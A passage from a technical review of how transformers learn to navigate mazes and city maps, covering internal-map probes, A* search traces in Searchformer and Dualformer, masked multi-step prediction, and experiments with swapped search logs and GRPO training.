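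The two studies set different standards. Vafa and colleagues count a map as recovered only if the model accepts exactly the sequences that are legal on the real map, and the random-walk model doesn't meet this standard. But its bad routes don't show that its internal map is bad. Good scores can also be misleading. A smaller model had a compression precision of 0.40 very early in training, when only 1.8% of its rides avoided illegal moves, because it gave similar wrong continuations after both of the routes being compared.

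### What the training routes leave out

The same internal tests give much poorer results for the models trained on shortest paths. The table compares them with the random-walk model:

| Training routes | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% |

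The difference is partly due to method. The shortest-path model does keep track of the taxi in some form, since a trained probe identified the current position 92.3% of the time, while comparison with the average vectors identified it only 53.9% of the time. But editing along the probe's directions moved the taxi successfully in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averages.

The amount of training doesn't explain the gap. The shortest-path model is much smaller and had far less data, but the model trained on noisy shortest paths is the same size as the random-walk model. It still did badly after processing about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeated passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model.

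The content of the routes is a better explanation, because shortest paths seldom show what happens after a wrong turn. In MIT's news article about the study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa similarly says that random Othello players eventually show all the possible moves, including bad ones that champions wouldn't make. A model trained on synthetic Othello games had a compression precision of 0.98, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

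A model trained on shortest paths could also fail Vafa and colleagues' standard for a recovered map because it learned its narrow data accurately. The standard requires the model to accept every legal turn, but the model should give almost no probability to a legal turn that never lies on a shortest path to the destination. The detours are better evidence of a practical weakness, because a taxi that has left the shortest path still needs a legal way to continue. Training on random walks also leaves gaps, as the failures late in long rides show.

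The training objective matters too, though apparently less. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a small network that predicts the transformer's next internal vector from its current one and the next token. This encourages the transformer to keep everything it needs in the current vector instead of looking it up again in the text. In the comparison in *World Modeling in Transformers*, which used models of equal size trained on the same walks, this objective raised the accuracy of the street probes from 81.9% to 94.8%, but raised compression precision only from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several future tokens also improves compression precision on the taxi data.

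### General language models and text mazes

General language models have to build their map of a new maze from the prompt, usually without special training on the format. In their April 2026 study, Li and colleagues gave four commercial models 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9. These are the shares of 5×5 mazes solved without examples, with a plain prompt and with an instruction to reason step by step:

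| Model | List, plain | Grid, plain | List, step by step | Grid, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 34% | 86% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 16% | 74% | 30% |

With a plain prompt, Gemini did much better on grids of characters than on connection lists. Lists had a large advantage only when the models reasoned in writing, and even then GPT-5-mini didn't benefit from them. A list may suit written reasoning because the model can look up one cell at a time and record which cells it has reached. On 9×9 mazes, Gemini's step-by-step accuracy fell to 42% with lists and 14% with grids.

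The scores probably underestimate all four models, because mazes with loops can have more than one valid path and Li and colleagues counted only exact matches with the stored one. This scoring rule should affect both formats, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Stronger models were available when the study appeared, so the accuracies are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

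Li and colleagues also asked the models four questions in a row about distances in the same maze, with the fourth repeating the first. Gemini usually wrote out its whole search again, while Claude often referred back to its earlier analysis. The researchers treat repeated calculation as a sign that models don't build up spatial knowledge, but this is weak evidence, because a model may repeat a search to check its answer or to answer each question in full.

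Their evidence is purely behavioural, as they acknowledge, and the taxi model shows that a model with an accurate map can still produce wrong routes. To settle the question for general language models, researchers would need to read and edit a model's internal vectors while it solves the same maze presented as a list and as a grid.

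## Training on the written steps of A* search

In Li and colleagues' maze experiments, three of the four commercial language models solved far more mazes from connection lists when they wrote out their reasoning first. Researchers can also train a small transformer to write out search steps before it answers, by placing a record of those steps, called a search trace, between the maze and the path in its training text. The best-studied traces come from A*, a search algorithm that always explores the most promising cell next.

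### The algorithm and its log

A* keeps a frontier, which is the set of cells it has reached but not yet explored. It scores each cell n in the frontier as

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of steps from the origin to n along the best route found so far, and h is an estimate of the steps still to go. The maze studies use the Manhattan distance to the target for h, which ignores walls. In each round, A* takes the cell with the lowest f out of the frontier, marks it as closed and adds its open neighbours. It stops when it closes the target.

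The Manhattan distance never overestimates the remaining steps, because walls can only make a route longer. So when A* closes a target with f = 5, no cell left in the frontier can lie on a shorter route. A loop-free maze has just one route to the target, so h affects only how many cells A* explores before reaching it.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, turned this process into text. Their program writes a "create" entry whenever A* adds a cell to the frontier and a "close" entry whenever it moves one out. Each entry gives the cell, then g, then h. For the example maze, with origin (0,0) and target (1,0), the entries are on the left:

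```
log entry               f    frontier afterwards
create (0,0) c0 c1      1    (0,0)
close  (0,0) c0 c1           empty
create (0,1) c1 c2      3    (0,1)
close  (0,1) c1 c2           empty
create (0,2) c2 c3      5    (0,2)
close  (0,2) c2 c3           empty
create (1,2) c3 c2      5    (1,2)
close  (1,2) c3 c2           empty
create (1,1) c4 c1      5    (1,1)
create (2,2) c4 c3      7    (1,1) (2,2)
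close  (1,1) c4 c1           (2,2)
create (1,0) c5 c0      5    (2,2) (1,0)
close  (1,0) c5 c0           (2,2)
plan   (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (1,1) (1,0)
```

The two columns on the right are not part of the log. A* has a choice between cells only after it closes (1,2), the fork. At that point (1,1) has f = 4 + 1 = 5 and (2,2) has f = 4 + 3 = 7, so A* closes (1,1). It never closes (2,2), the dead end, which appears in the log only once, when A* creates it.

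The original format splits each cell into two coordinates, so an entry such as "create 0 1 c1 c2" takes five tokens, and it repeats the word "plan" before every cell of the path. The log above would be 65 tokens long in that format, and the path 18. The original mazes mark whole cells as walls, as HRM's do, instead of listing connections, and most have several routes to the target.

### What the log leaves to the model

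To write the next entry correctly, a model has to work out several things, and the information for them is in different places:

| What the model has to work out | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| Which neighbours of the closed cell are free | the prompt |
| Which of these are new, or now cheaper to reach | earlier entries |
| The g and h of each new cell | the last "close" entry and the target's coordinates |
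| Which frontier cell has the lowest f | every "create" entry without a matching "close" |
| The path | the order of the entries |

Only the first task involves walls, and the model can't do it from the log alone. After A* closes (0,0), the log doesn't yet show whether (1,0) is free, so the model has to get this from the prompt through its internal vectors. The prompts in these studies list the wall cells, so any cell not listed as a wall is free.

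Jirpy has to choose a branch in a single pass through its layers, so any frontier it uses can exist only in its vectors. A model that writes a log gets another pass for every token, and the entries preserve the results of earlier passes, so it doesn't have to hold the whole search in its vectors at once. The log never lists the frontier, however, so the model has to work it out by finding the cells that A* has created but not closed. The log also gives g and h but not their sum, so the model has to add each pair of costs and compare the totals. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) makes the general point that a model trained to predict a search must still learn to do internally whatever parts of it the text leaves out.

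The log also omits each cell's parent, the cell from which A* reached it. A model can recover the parent of (1,1), because the last "close" entry before (1,1) is for (1,2). But parents lead from the target back to the origin, and the model has to write the path forwards. If A* has explored two branches from the origin, the model must identify which one reached the target before it can write the first step. On a long path, a six-layer decoder has too few layers to follow the parents back one at a time.

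Ma and Sojoudi show how two attention heads could produce a simpler kind of trace, which lists only the nodes visited in a depth-first search. One head finds the edges that leave the current node, raises the scores of the nodes they lead to, and cancels the scores of nodes already in the trace. The other head gives a smaller score to the current node's parent. The model therefore moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise returns to the parent.

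Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can produce these two heads, given a fixed first layer and carefully chosen examples. In their test on 64,325 search states from random graphs, the model needed about 500 times as much training to handle one kind of state correctly as it needed for all the others. In these states, the search steps forward from a node that also has an edge back to its parent. Connections in a maze run both ways, so this would be true of every forward step after the first. A* also compares costs across the whole frontier, which neither head does.

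### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained transformers with an encoder that processes the maze and a decoder that writes the log and then the path while attending to the encoder's output. Both halves use rotary position embeddings. The smallest model has 15 million parameters and six layers in each half, and the largest used on mazes has 175 million parameters and nine layers in each half. For comparison, they also trained "solution-only" models that write the path without writing the log first.

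The maze generator turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls and picks a random start and goal. It keeps a maze only if the shortest path has at least as many steps as the maze has rows, which rules out the easiest mazes. No test maze appears in the training set.

In one experiment, A* always broke ties the same way, so each maze had one correct output and a single wrong token counted as a failure. Lehnert and colleagues report that the models trained on logs reproduced sequences thousands of tokens long without an error for more than 90% of test mazes. If errors are independent, reaching 90% even on 1,500-token sequences requires an error rate of about one token in 14,000.

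They don't give a maze size for the 90% figure, and it can't hold for every size. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* lists their results for models trained on 100,000 mazes:

| Model | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15M, path only | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| 175M, path only | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
| 175M, log and path | 98.5% | 90.4% | 70.2% |

The log of A*'s steps adds less than 4 percentage points on the smallest mazes but 51 points on the largest. Making the path-only model almost twelve times as large adds only 6 points on the 30×30 mazes. More training data helps it more than the extra size does. With a large enough training set, the path-only models caught up with the weakest of the models that write a log, so a model can learn the task without the log.

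Lehnert and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra computation a model can do while it writes, but its training could also be responsible. Sequences with a log are on average about ten times as long as the paths alone, so each maze gives the model about ten times as many tokens to learn from. Most of these tokens record a small step that the model can check against the prompt or the recent log. A model trained only on paths gets no direct feedback about the cells it should have considered and rejected.

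### Shorter logs through bootstrapping

Lehnert and colleagues then tried to make a model search more efficiently than the A* program it had learned from. They call the method search dynamics bootstrapping:

1. Train a model on logs from a version of A* that breaks ties at random, so that it learns to write different logs for the same puzzle.
2. Let it write 32 outputs for each training puzzle.
3. Replace the original log with the shortest of these if it is shorter and ends in an optimal path. Otherwise, keep the original.
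4. Train the model for another 10,000 steps on the new set, and repeat.

The name Searchformer strictly refers to the models this process produces, although later papers also use it for the maze models. After three rounds, Searchformer's logs for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks, were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. This comparison covers only puzzles the models solved optimally, and the researchers report no such saving for mazes. Over the same three rounds, the share of the 200 test puzzles that the 45-million-parameter model solved optimally rose from 90.8% to 93.7%.

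The example maze shows how choosing short logs could push some of the search back inside the model. Put the origin at (1,1) and the target at (0,0). A* first closes (1,0), which is next to the target but behind a wall, and creates (2,0). Now two cells are tied:

| Cell in the frontier | g | h | f | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 1 | 3 | 4 | to the target |
| (2,0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | to a dead end |

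The log has 14 entries if A* never closes (2,0) and 16 if it does. A* has no basis for choosing between (2,0) and (1,2), but a model trained on the shortest logs should learn to favor (1,2). To do this reliably in new mazes, it would have to detect the dead end before writing anything about it. Bootstrapping may have taught Searchformer this kind of lookahead or just a rule of thumb that works well in small Sokoban puzzles, and the length of the logs doesn't show which.

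### Dropping parts of the log

Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, shortened the logs more directly. Each time a maze came up in training, they randomly chose how much of its log to show:

| Version | What the log still contains | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | everything | 45% |
| Level 1 | "create" entries with costs | 16.7% |
| Level 2 | "create" entries without costs | 16.7% |
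| Level 3 | about 70% of those entries | 16.7% |
| Level 4 | nothing | 5% |

The resulting model, Dualformer, can write a log or go straight to the path. A control token at the start of the output selects the mode, and without it the model picks one itself. The next table compares Dualformer with ordinary models of the same size (15 million parameters) on 1,000 new 30×30 mazes. All of them learned from 100,000 mazes. A maze counts as solved if any of 64 sampled outputs contains an optimal path, which is much more lenient than an exact match on one attempt:

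| Model | Average log, in tokens | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on paths only | none | 30.0% |
| Dualformer, told to skip the log | none | 80.0% |
| Trained on complete logs | 1,538 | 93.3% |
| Dualformer, told to write a log | 854 | 97.6% |
| Dualformer, free to choose | 617 | 96.6% |

The first two rows help separate the two explanations for Searchformer's gain. Neither model writes a log at test time, so the 50-point difference must come from training. Su and colleagues also tried mixing complete logs with bare paths, but none of the proportions they tested matched Dualformer, so the partly shortened logs seem to matter. They may help by training the model to do a little more of the search internally each time. Writing a log at test time adds another 17.6 points, so the extra computation helps too.

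Dualformer is also sensitive to the number of walls. One version learned from 20×20 mazes in which 30% to 50% of the cells were walls. When it wrote logs for mazes with 10% or 20% walls, which a person would find easier, it solved none of the 50 test mazes at either density. Su and colleagues suspect the prompts were too short, since fewer walls mean fewer tokens. Stan has a similar weakness with prompts longer than those in its training data.

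The logs may also have been unusual, because with few walls many cells have the same f, and A* with random tie-breaking can search a large part of the grid. Repeating wall entries in the prompt would lengthen it without changing the maze. The results could be compared with those from mazes that have more walls.

### Keeping the frontier within reach

The A* log spreads the frontier over hundreds of entries, and later work suggests that this makes the search harder to continue. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, trained transformers to write the order in which a search visits the nodes of a tree. In depth-first search, a model has to find all the children it has already visited before it can tell whether to return to the parent. If it finds each one with probability r, it finds all k of them with probability

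r^k

and the measured accuracy followed this curve closely up to large k. At r = 0.99, a model would recover all the members of a set of 50 only 61% of the time. Rewriting the trace so that each step lists the visited children made depth-first search as easy to learn as breadth-first search, whose next node is easy to find in the text.

Phua and colleagues also found a problem that rewriting didn't solve. On logic puzzles and similar tasks, their transformers made different decisions in the same state depending on the route the search took to reach it, even though the correct decision depends only on the state. Blocking attention to earlier decisions, while leaving the puzzle and the current state visible, removed this dependence. Phua and colleagues didn't test mazes, but the next correct "close" entry in an A* log also depends only on the current frontier and its costs (apart from ties).

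Searchformer can produce long runs without an error even though the frontier is scattered through the log, at least on mazes of moderate size. Its accuracy is lower on 30×30 mazes. This may be because retrieval gets harder as the log grows, but those mazes also have longer paths and more walls to look up.

*Transformers in the Dark* (2026) uses traces that list every unvisited state at each step, with a number beside each one, so the model only has to output a number. An A* log in this style would put the whole frontier right next to the decision, but it would be longer because it would repeat most of the frontier at every step.

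In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) remove the frontier from the model's context. They criticise Searchformer for having to process an ever-growing log, and give their transformer only the block of text needed for the current step. A program outside the model stores the other blocks. For depth-first search in loop-free mazes from 11×11 to 31×31, the program stores them in a stack, and the model's output determines what it adds or removes.

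A model trained on the written steps of A* search does not need to represent the frontier in its vectors. It still has to work out what to do with the current block, but that is closer to a single lookup than to a search. Solving mazes this way is good evidence that a transformer can learn the individual steps, but little evidence about whether it could keep track of the whole maze on its own.

### Predicting many steps at once

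Searchformer gets its extra training signal from a log. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* gets one from the path itself by changing what the model has to predict. Ordinary next-token training minimises

L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

so the model always sees the correct path up to the current cell. The alternative, called MLM-U, hides a random selection of tokens and minimises

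L = −log P(hidden tokens | visible tokens)

averaged over many selections. The share of hidden tokens is itself random, anywhere from none to all. At test time the model still writes the path from left to right, one token at a time.

The researchers trained models with 8 million parameters on 100,000 depth-first mazes of each size and counted only exact matches with the shortest path:

| Training | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
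|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 45.2% | 24.4% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| MLM-U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |

The example path suggests why hiding tokens could help. In next-token training, the model predicts (0,2) after seeing (0,0) and (0,1), which only requires following the corridor. The same is true of every step except the one at the fork. A model can therefore get most of its predictions right without learning to plan, and after a wrong prediction the training text still supplies the correct cell. If (0,1), (0,2) and (1,2) are hidden, the model sees only the origin and the last two cells of the path, and it has to find a route across the three-cell gap between them. When most of the path is hidden, it has to plan nearly the whole route.

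MLM-U also trains the model to work backwards. If the end of the path is visible and the beginning is hidden, the model can start from the target, where the wrong turns are different from those it would meet starting from the origin.

A second explanation is that MLM-U makes memorising harder. For a path of six cells, next-token training always makes the same six predictions from the same contexts, while MLM-U can hide one or more of the cells in 63 ways. The next-token models learned their 10×10 training mazes faster than the MLM-U models but solved fewer than half of the new ones. The MLM-U models solved all the new 10×10 mazes after training on only 25,000 mazes. Jirpy solved most 6×6 mazes after next-token training on five million mazes, which also suggests that next-token training does better with plenty of data. Training both kinds of model on mazes that never repeat would show how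 much of MLM-U's advantage remains when memorising doesn't help.

The next-token model's failed paths are consistent with either account. On 30×30 mazes, the model gets 25.1% of path tokens and 18.8% of complete paths right. Because these figures are so close, most failed paths must leave the correct route early or become misaligned with it, rather than contain one small mistake near the end.

The training objective does not account for all of MLM-U's advantage. The MLM-U models have an encoder and a decoder, while the next-token models have only a decoder, though the researchers chose the decoder-only design because it worked better for next-token training. The precision of the rotary position embeddings also mattered, as MLM-U solved 40% of 30×30 mazes with 16-bit numbers and 93.8% with 32-bit numbers. At 16 bits, it often found the right route but skipped or repeated cells.

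The researchers also trained MLM-U on Lehnert and colleagues' mazes. With 8 million parameters and no logs, it solved 85.5% of the 30×30 mazes, compared with 70.2% for the 175-million-parameter model with logs. This comparison may be unfair to the larger model because Lehnert and colleagues' exact-match test covers the whole output, so a correct path after a log with one wrong token would count as a failure. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that Searchformer's maze models often write a correct path after an invalid log. Scoring only the paths of both models would show which solves more mazes. Even so, MLM-U's result shows that a transformer can solve most mazes of this size without writing out any search steps.

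### No probes for walls or frontiers

No published study appears to have probed a model trained on search traces for representations of the maze's walls or the search frontier. The evidence about Searchformer and Dualformer comes entirely from their outputs, and researchers likewise measured only the accuracy of MLM-U's paths.

The closest work examines other tasks or other parts of the network. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trains linear probes on transformers that learn tasks such as sorting with written reasoning. One probe uses the vector at the end of the question to test whether the model has already computed the answer. The same method would suit Dualformer, which can often produce an optimal path without a log. If a probe could decode the path as well when Dualformer was about to write a log as when it was about to skip one, the log would be less important than it looks.

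*Library of Layers (LoL)* trains a transformer on 7.2 million loop-free 8×8 mazes. Each maze has a separate trace for each of five strategies, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and A*. A router chooses which layers to run, and the study measures how consistently it picks the same layers for a given strategy. This measurement could show that A* and depth-first search use different parts of the network, but not what those parts store about the maze.

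The most useful places to probe Searchformer are probably in the decoder. Finding the walls in the encoder would show little, as with HRM, because the prompt already lists them. Right after a "close" entry, the decoder needs information about which neighbours of that cell are free. Just before the next "close" entry, it needs to identify the frontier cell with the lowest f. Probes at these two points could show whether the decoder gathers the whole maze and the whole frontier or only the facts it needs for the next entry.

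The log would also make interventions easier to interpret, because each entry shows one small step of the model's work. In the 5×5 version of the example maze, researchers could edit the encoder's output so that (1,0), the wall cell between the start and the goal, looks free. If the decoder uses that information, it should write "create 1 0 c1 c1" soon after it closes the start, long before it writes the path. If the entry appeared but the path still took the detour, the model would be using its record of the walls to write the log without using the log to choose the path.

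## Whether the written search produces the path

A model trained on A* logs writes out a search and then a path. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025, revised 2026), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested in two ways whether the model gets the path from the search. They checked their models' logs against the rules of A*, and they trained other models on logs that belonged to the wrong mazes.

### Checking a log entry by entry

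The researchers took the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained it from random weights on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells, each with an A* log and a path. They trained one model on mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which picks each possible loop-free maze with equal probability, and another on Searchformer-style mazes, which can contain loops.

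Both models were then tested on 1,000 new mazes of each of five types. Four were the two training types and two more loop-free types, Kruskal (many short dead ends) and depth-first (long corridors). The fifth, Drunkard's Walk, has open caves carved by a random walk.

The checker replays each log with its own frontier and its own list of closed cells, and it records the first error. The examples below use the 5×5 version of the example maze, where the start is (0,0), the goal is (2,0) and the cell between them is a wall. The percentages cover all 5,000 test mazes:

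| First error | Example | Trained on Wilson mazes | Trained on Searchformer-style mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed entry | "create 0 1 c1", with one cost missing | 35.8% | 31.1% |
| Closing a cell that isn't in the frontier | closing (0,3) before creating it | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Path doesn't match the log | the log follows the detour, the path cuts through (1,0) | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Entering a wall | creating (1,0) | 3.0% | 3.3% |
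| Other errors | closing (0,0) twice | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| No error | | 42.6% | 39.7% |

The other errors also include creating a cell that isn't next to the one just closed and ending the log before closing the goal.

This test is strict about the errors it covers, since a single bad entry makes a log of hundreds of entries invalid. However, none of the error types covers breaking the rule that distinguishes A* from other searches, which is to close the frontier cell with the lowest f. A log in which the maze is explored in a different order could therefore pass.

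### Valid logs and correct paths

Valmeekam and colleagues report how many paths were correct and how many of those followed a valid log. Combining these figures with the error counts gives approximate shares for the model trained on Wilson mazes:

| | Log follows the rules | Log breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct path | 41.7% | 1.7% |
| Wrong path | 8.2% | 48.3% |

About one in six of the logs that follow the rules is followed by a wrong path. In these cases the model wrote a search that reached the goal, then failed to write the route it had found. Failure at this step is plausible because the log omits each cell's parent.

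In the table, the path is correct after 84% of the valid logs and only 3% of the invalid ones, so the researchers' description of "a pronounced lack of correlation" between correct paths and valid logs seems too strong. The 2,000 mazes of the two types with loops exaggerate the difference, because this model solved none of them. But even if every maze where only the log or only the path was right were loop-free, the path would be correct after 84% of the valid logs and 17% of the invalid ones on loop-free mazes. A valid log is therefore a good sign that the path will be right, but this doesn't show that the log produces the path, because an easy maze could make both easier to write.

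The link weakens on harder mazes. The researchers trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens:

| Length of the A* log | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Longer logs have more entries that could be wrong, so validity would fall somewhat even if the model relied on its log to the same extent throughout. Still, nearly half of the correct paths on the hardest mazes come after a log with at least one error.

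### Training on logs from other mazes

For the swap experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the logs among the training mazes. Each maze kept its correct path but received a log of A* searching some other maze, with a different start and goal. The log still had the right form and recorded moves between neighbouring cells, but it contained nothing about the maze in the prompt.

The table gives the share of correct paths on each type of maze:

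| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct logs | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped logs | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style, correct logs | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped logs | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

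None of the swapped models' logs were valid. They usually failed because the model closed a cell that wasn't the start, or a cell that was a wall in the current maze. Yet on Wilson mazes, training with irrelevant logs raised accuracy by 73 percentage points over training on paths alone. The study has no paths-only model for Searchformer-style mazes, so it doesn't show how much swapped logs help there.

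Swapped logs kept their advantage on Searchformer-style mazes when the researchers repeated the training from different random weights (86.8% against 64.9%) and when they shuffled the logs differently (86.4%). The appendix reports low log validity for the repeated correct-log model, between 18.7% and 62.3%, but these figures are probably shares of all outputs, since each is slightly below the path accuracy on the same mazes. As shares of correct paths, they would be 91% to 98%.

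A model trained on correct logs has a harder task than one trained on swapped logs, which can write any typical log. It has to keep track of a real search, and a mistake can send it down a false route or leave it writing until it runs out of space. If it does worse because its own mistakes mislead it, its lower accuracy would be a sign that it uses the log.

The researchers also mixed correct and swapped logs in smaller training sets of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was 60% to 65% with the mixtures, and higher when the logs were all correct or all swapped. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. In a mixture, the maze doesn't determine which kind of log follows, so the model has to learn two incompatible ways of continuing the same prompt.

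### Where a swapped model gets the walls

The swapped model trained on Wilson mazes finds the correct path in 83.3% of new mazes, although its log describes a different maze. Its outputs therefore imply that it takes the walls from the prompt and works out the route in its internal vectors, which Valmeekam and colleagues didn't examine.

The inference depends on the logs containing no useful information about the current maze. Training gives the model no reason to put any there, because the shuffled logs are independent of the mazes. But the checker can't confirm that the logs contain none, because a swapped log usually fails at the first cell it closes and would count as invalid even if later entries traced part of the correct route. Comparing the cells in each log with the correct path, and with the paths of unrelated mazes, would show whether the log overlaps the correct path more than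 expected by chance.

To look for the map itself, researchers could train probes on the vector at the last token of the log, just before the path begins. One set would predict which cells are on the correct path through the prompted maze, and another the route in the log. If only the first set worked, the model would have planned the route without using the search it wrote. Probes at earlier tokens could show when the plan forms. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) makes a similar measurement on a transformer trained on A* traces for arithmetic puzzles. As the model writes, it becomes easier to predict from its vectors whether its final answer will be correct.

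To test whether the model uses the prompt's walls, researchers could keep the log fixed in the 5×5 example and edit the prompt's vectors so that they encode the wall at (1,0) as a free cell. A swapped model that takes the walls from the prompt should then go straight down to the goal in two steps.

### Format, extra computation and scale

A swapped log could help without containing anything about the current maze. It gives the model thousands of examples of neighbouring cells, which teach it the lattice. At test time, the model could also use the extra passes through its layers to solve the maze while writing something irrelevant. The study can't separate these explanations because it has no model trained with meaningless filler of the same length, which would provide the extra passes but no such examples.

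The paths-only baseline is also unusually weak. Transformers trained with MLM-U can learn to solve large mazes without logs, but next-token training on paths performs badly on them. Swapped logs may simply help training get past this difficulty.

Extra length alone doesn't seem to be enough. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained small transformers to find the cheapest path through graphs arranged in layers. Every trace was correct, but the order and length of the steps varied:

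| Order of the search | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Layer by layer | 33 |
| Random | 43 |
| Depth-first | 58 |
| Layer by layer, with repeated steps | 65 |

With the same number of training tokens, depth-first traces gave the best results, although they covered fewer graphs. Random order did worst of the three orders without repeated steps, even though its traces were longer than the layer-by-layer ones. Repeating steps didn't help and sometimes hurt. Alberghi and colleagues found that models trained on depth-first traces were more confident in their next token, and suggest predictable small steps make training easier. This explanation fits the finding that consistency mattered in the maze mixtures, but it doesn't explain why a trace for the wrong problem would help.

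Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose treating the intermediate text as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely:

P(correct | maze + added text) > P(correct | maze)

The added text doesn't have to mean anything to a human reader. This account fits the swap result well but doesn't explain what the text changes inside the model. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite Dualformer as evidence that wrong traces help, but this is less convincing because Dualformer's traces are correct logs with some entries dropped, and the remaining entries are still true of the maze.

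A study of school mathematics, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026), supports the idea that a model can benefit from form alone. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, a pre-trained model with one billion parameters answered 43.6% of problems correctly in two attempts, compared with 13.8% when all the solutions contained errors. Reinforcement learning then brought both to about 60%. The same reinforcement learning reached 69.3% when it started from eight short examples with false sums, and 35.0% when it started without examples. The model had already learned much from pre-training, so a few examples could be enough to show it how to lay out an answer. The maze models started from random weights and had no such knowledge.

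Original training may also explain why swapped logs stop helping in a larger model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained language model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with logs written as English sentences:

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
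| Correct logs | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped logs | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with those from the smaller models, citing the gain over the model before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on paths alone produces the same gain. Compared with paths alone, swapped logs did worse on four of the five maze types, and correct logs had a clear advantage on depth-first mazes. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have seen maze problems before and needed to learn only the answer format.

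The closest follow-up also finds no benefit from swapped traces. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems whose steps a program can check. Two of them also worked on the maze study. The table gives the share of correct answers on new problems:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
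|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the swapped model had almost no useful ability left on the longest problems. The scrambled traces never passed the checker either, but they still helped a lot, probably because the end of each trace belonged to the right problem.

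Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes change the layout of a fixed-size grid, while their own longer problems need more sequential steps. A model can solve a short problem in its internal vectors, but needs written steps when the calculation is too long for one pass. To test this on mazes, researchers could measure how the swapped model's accuracy changes with path length. Valmeekam and colleagues tested longer searches only on a model trained with correct logs.

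No independent group appears to have repeated the swap experiment on mazes.

### Reinforcement learning rewards the path

Valmeekam and colleagues next trained the models further with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), using 10,000 new mazes of the type each model already knew. For each maze, the model writes a group of 16 outputs. Each output i receives a reward rᵢ, and training raises or lowers its probability according to

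Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct path gets a reward of 1 and a wrong path gets 0, and four of the 16 paths are correct. Each correct output then gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. This value applies to the whole output, including the log, so training makes a false log entry more likely if the path after it is correct.

The table shows the results on new mazes of the training type:

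| Training before GRPO | Correct paths, before | After | Valid logs among correct paths, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct logs | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped logs | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Searchformer-style, correct logs | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped logs | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

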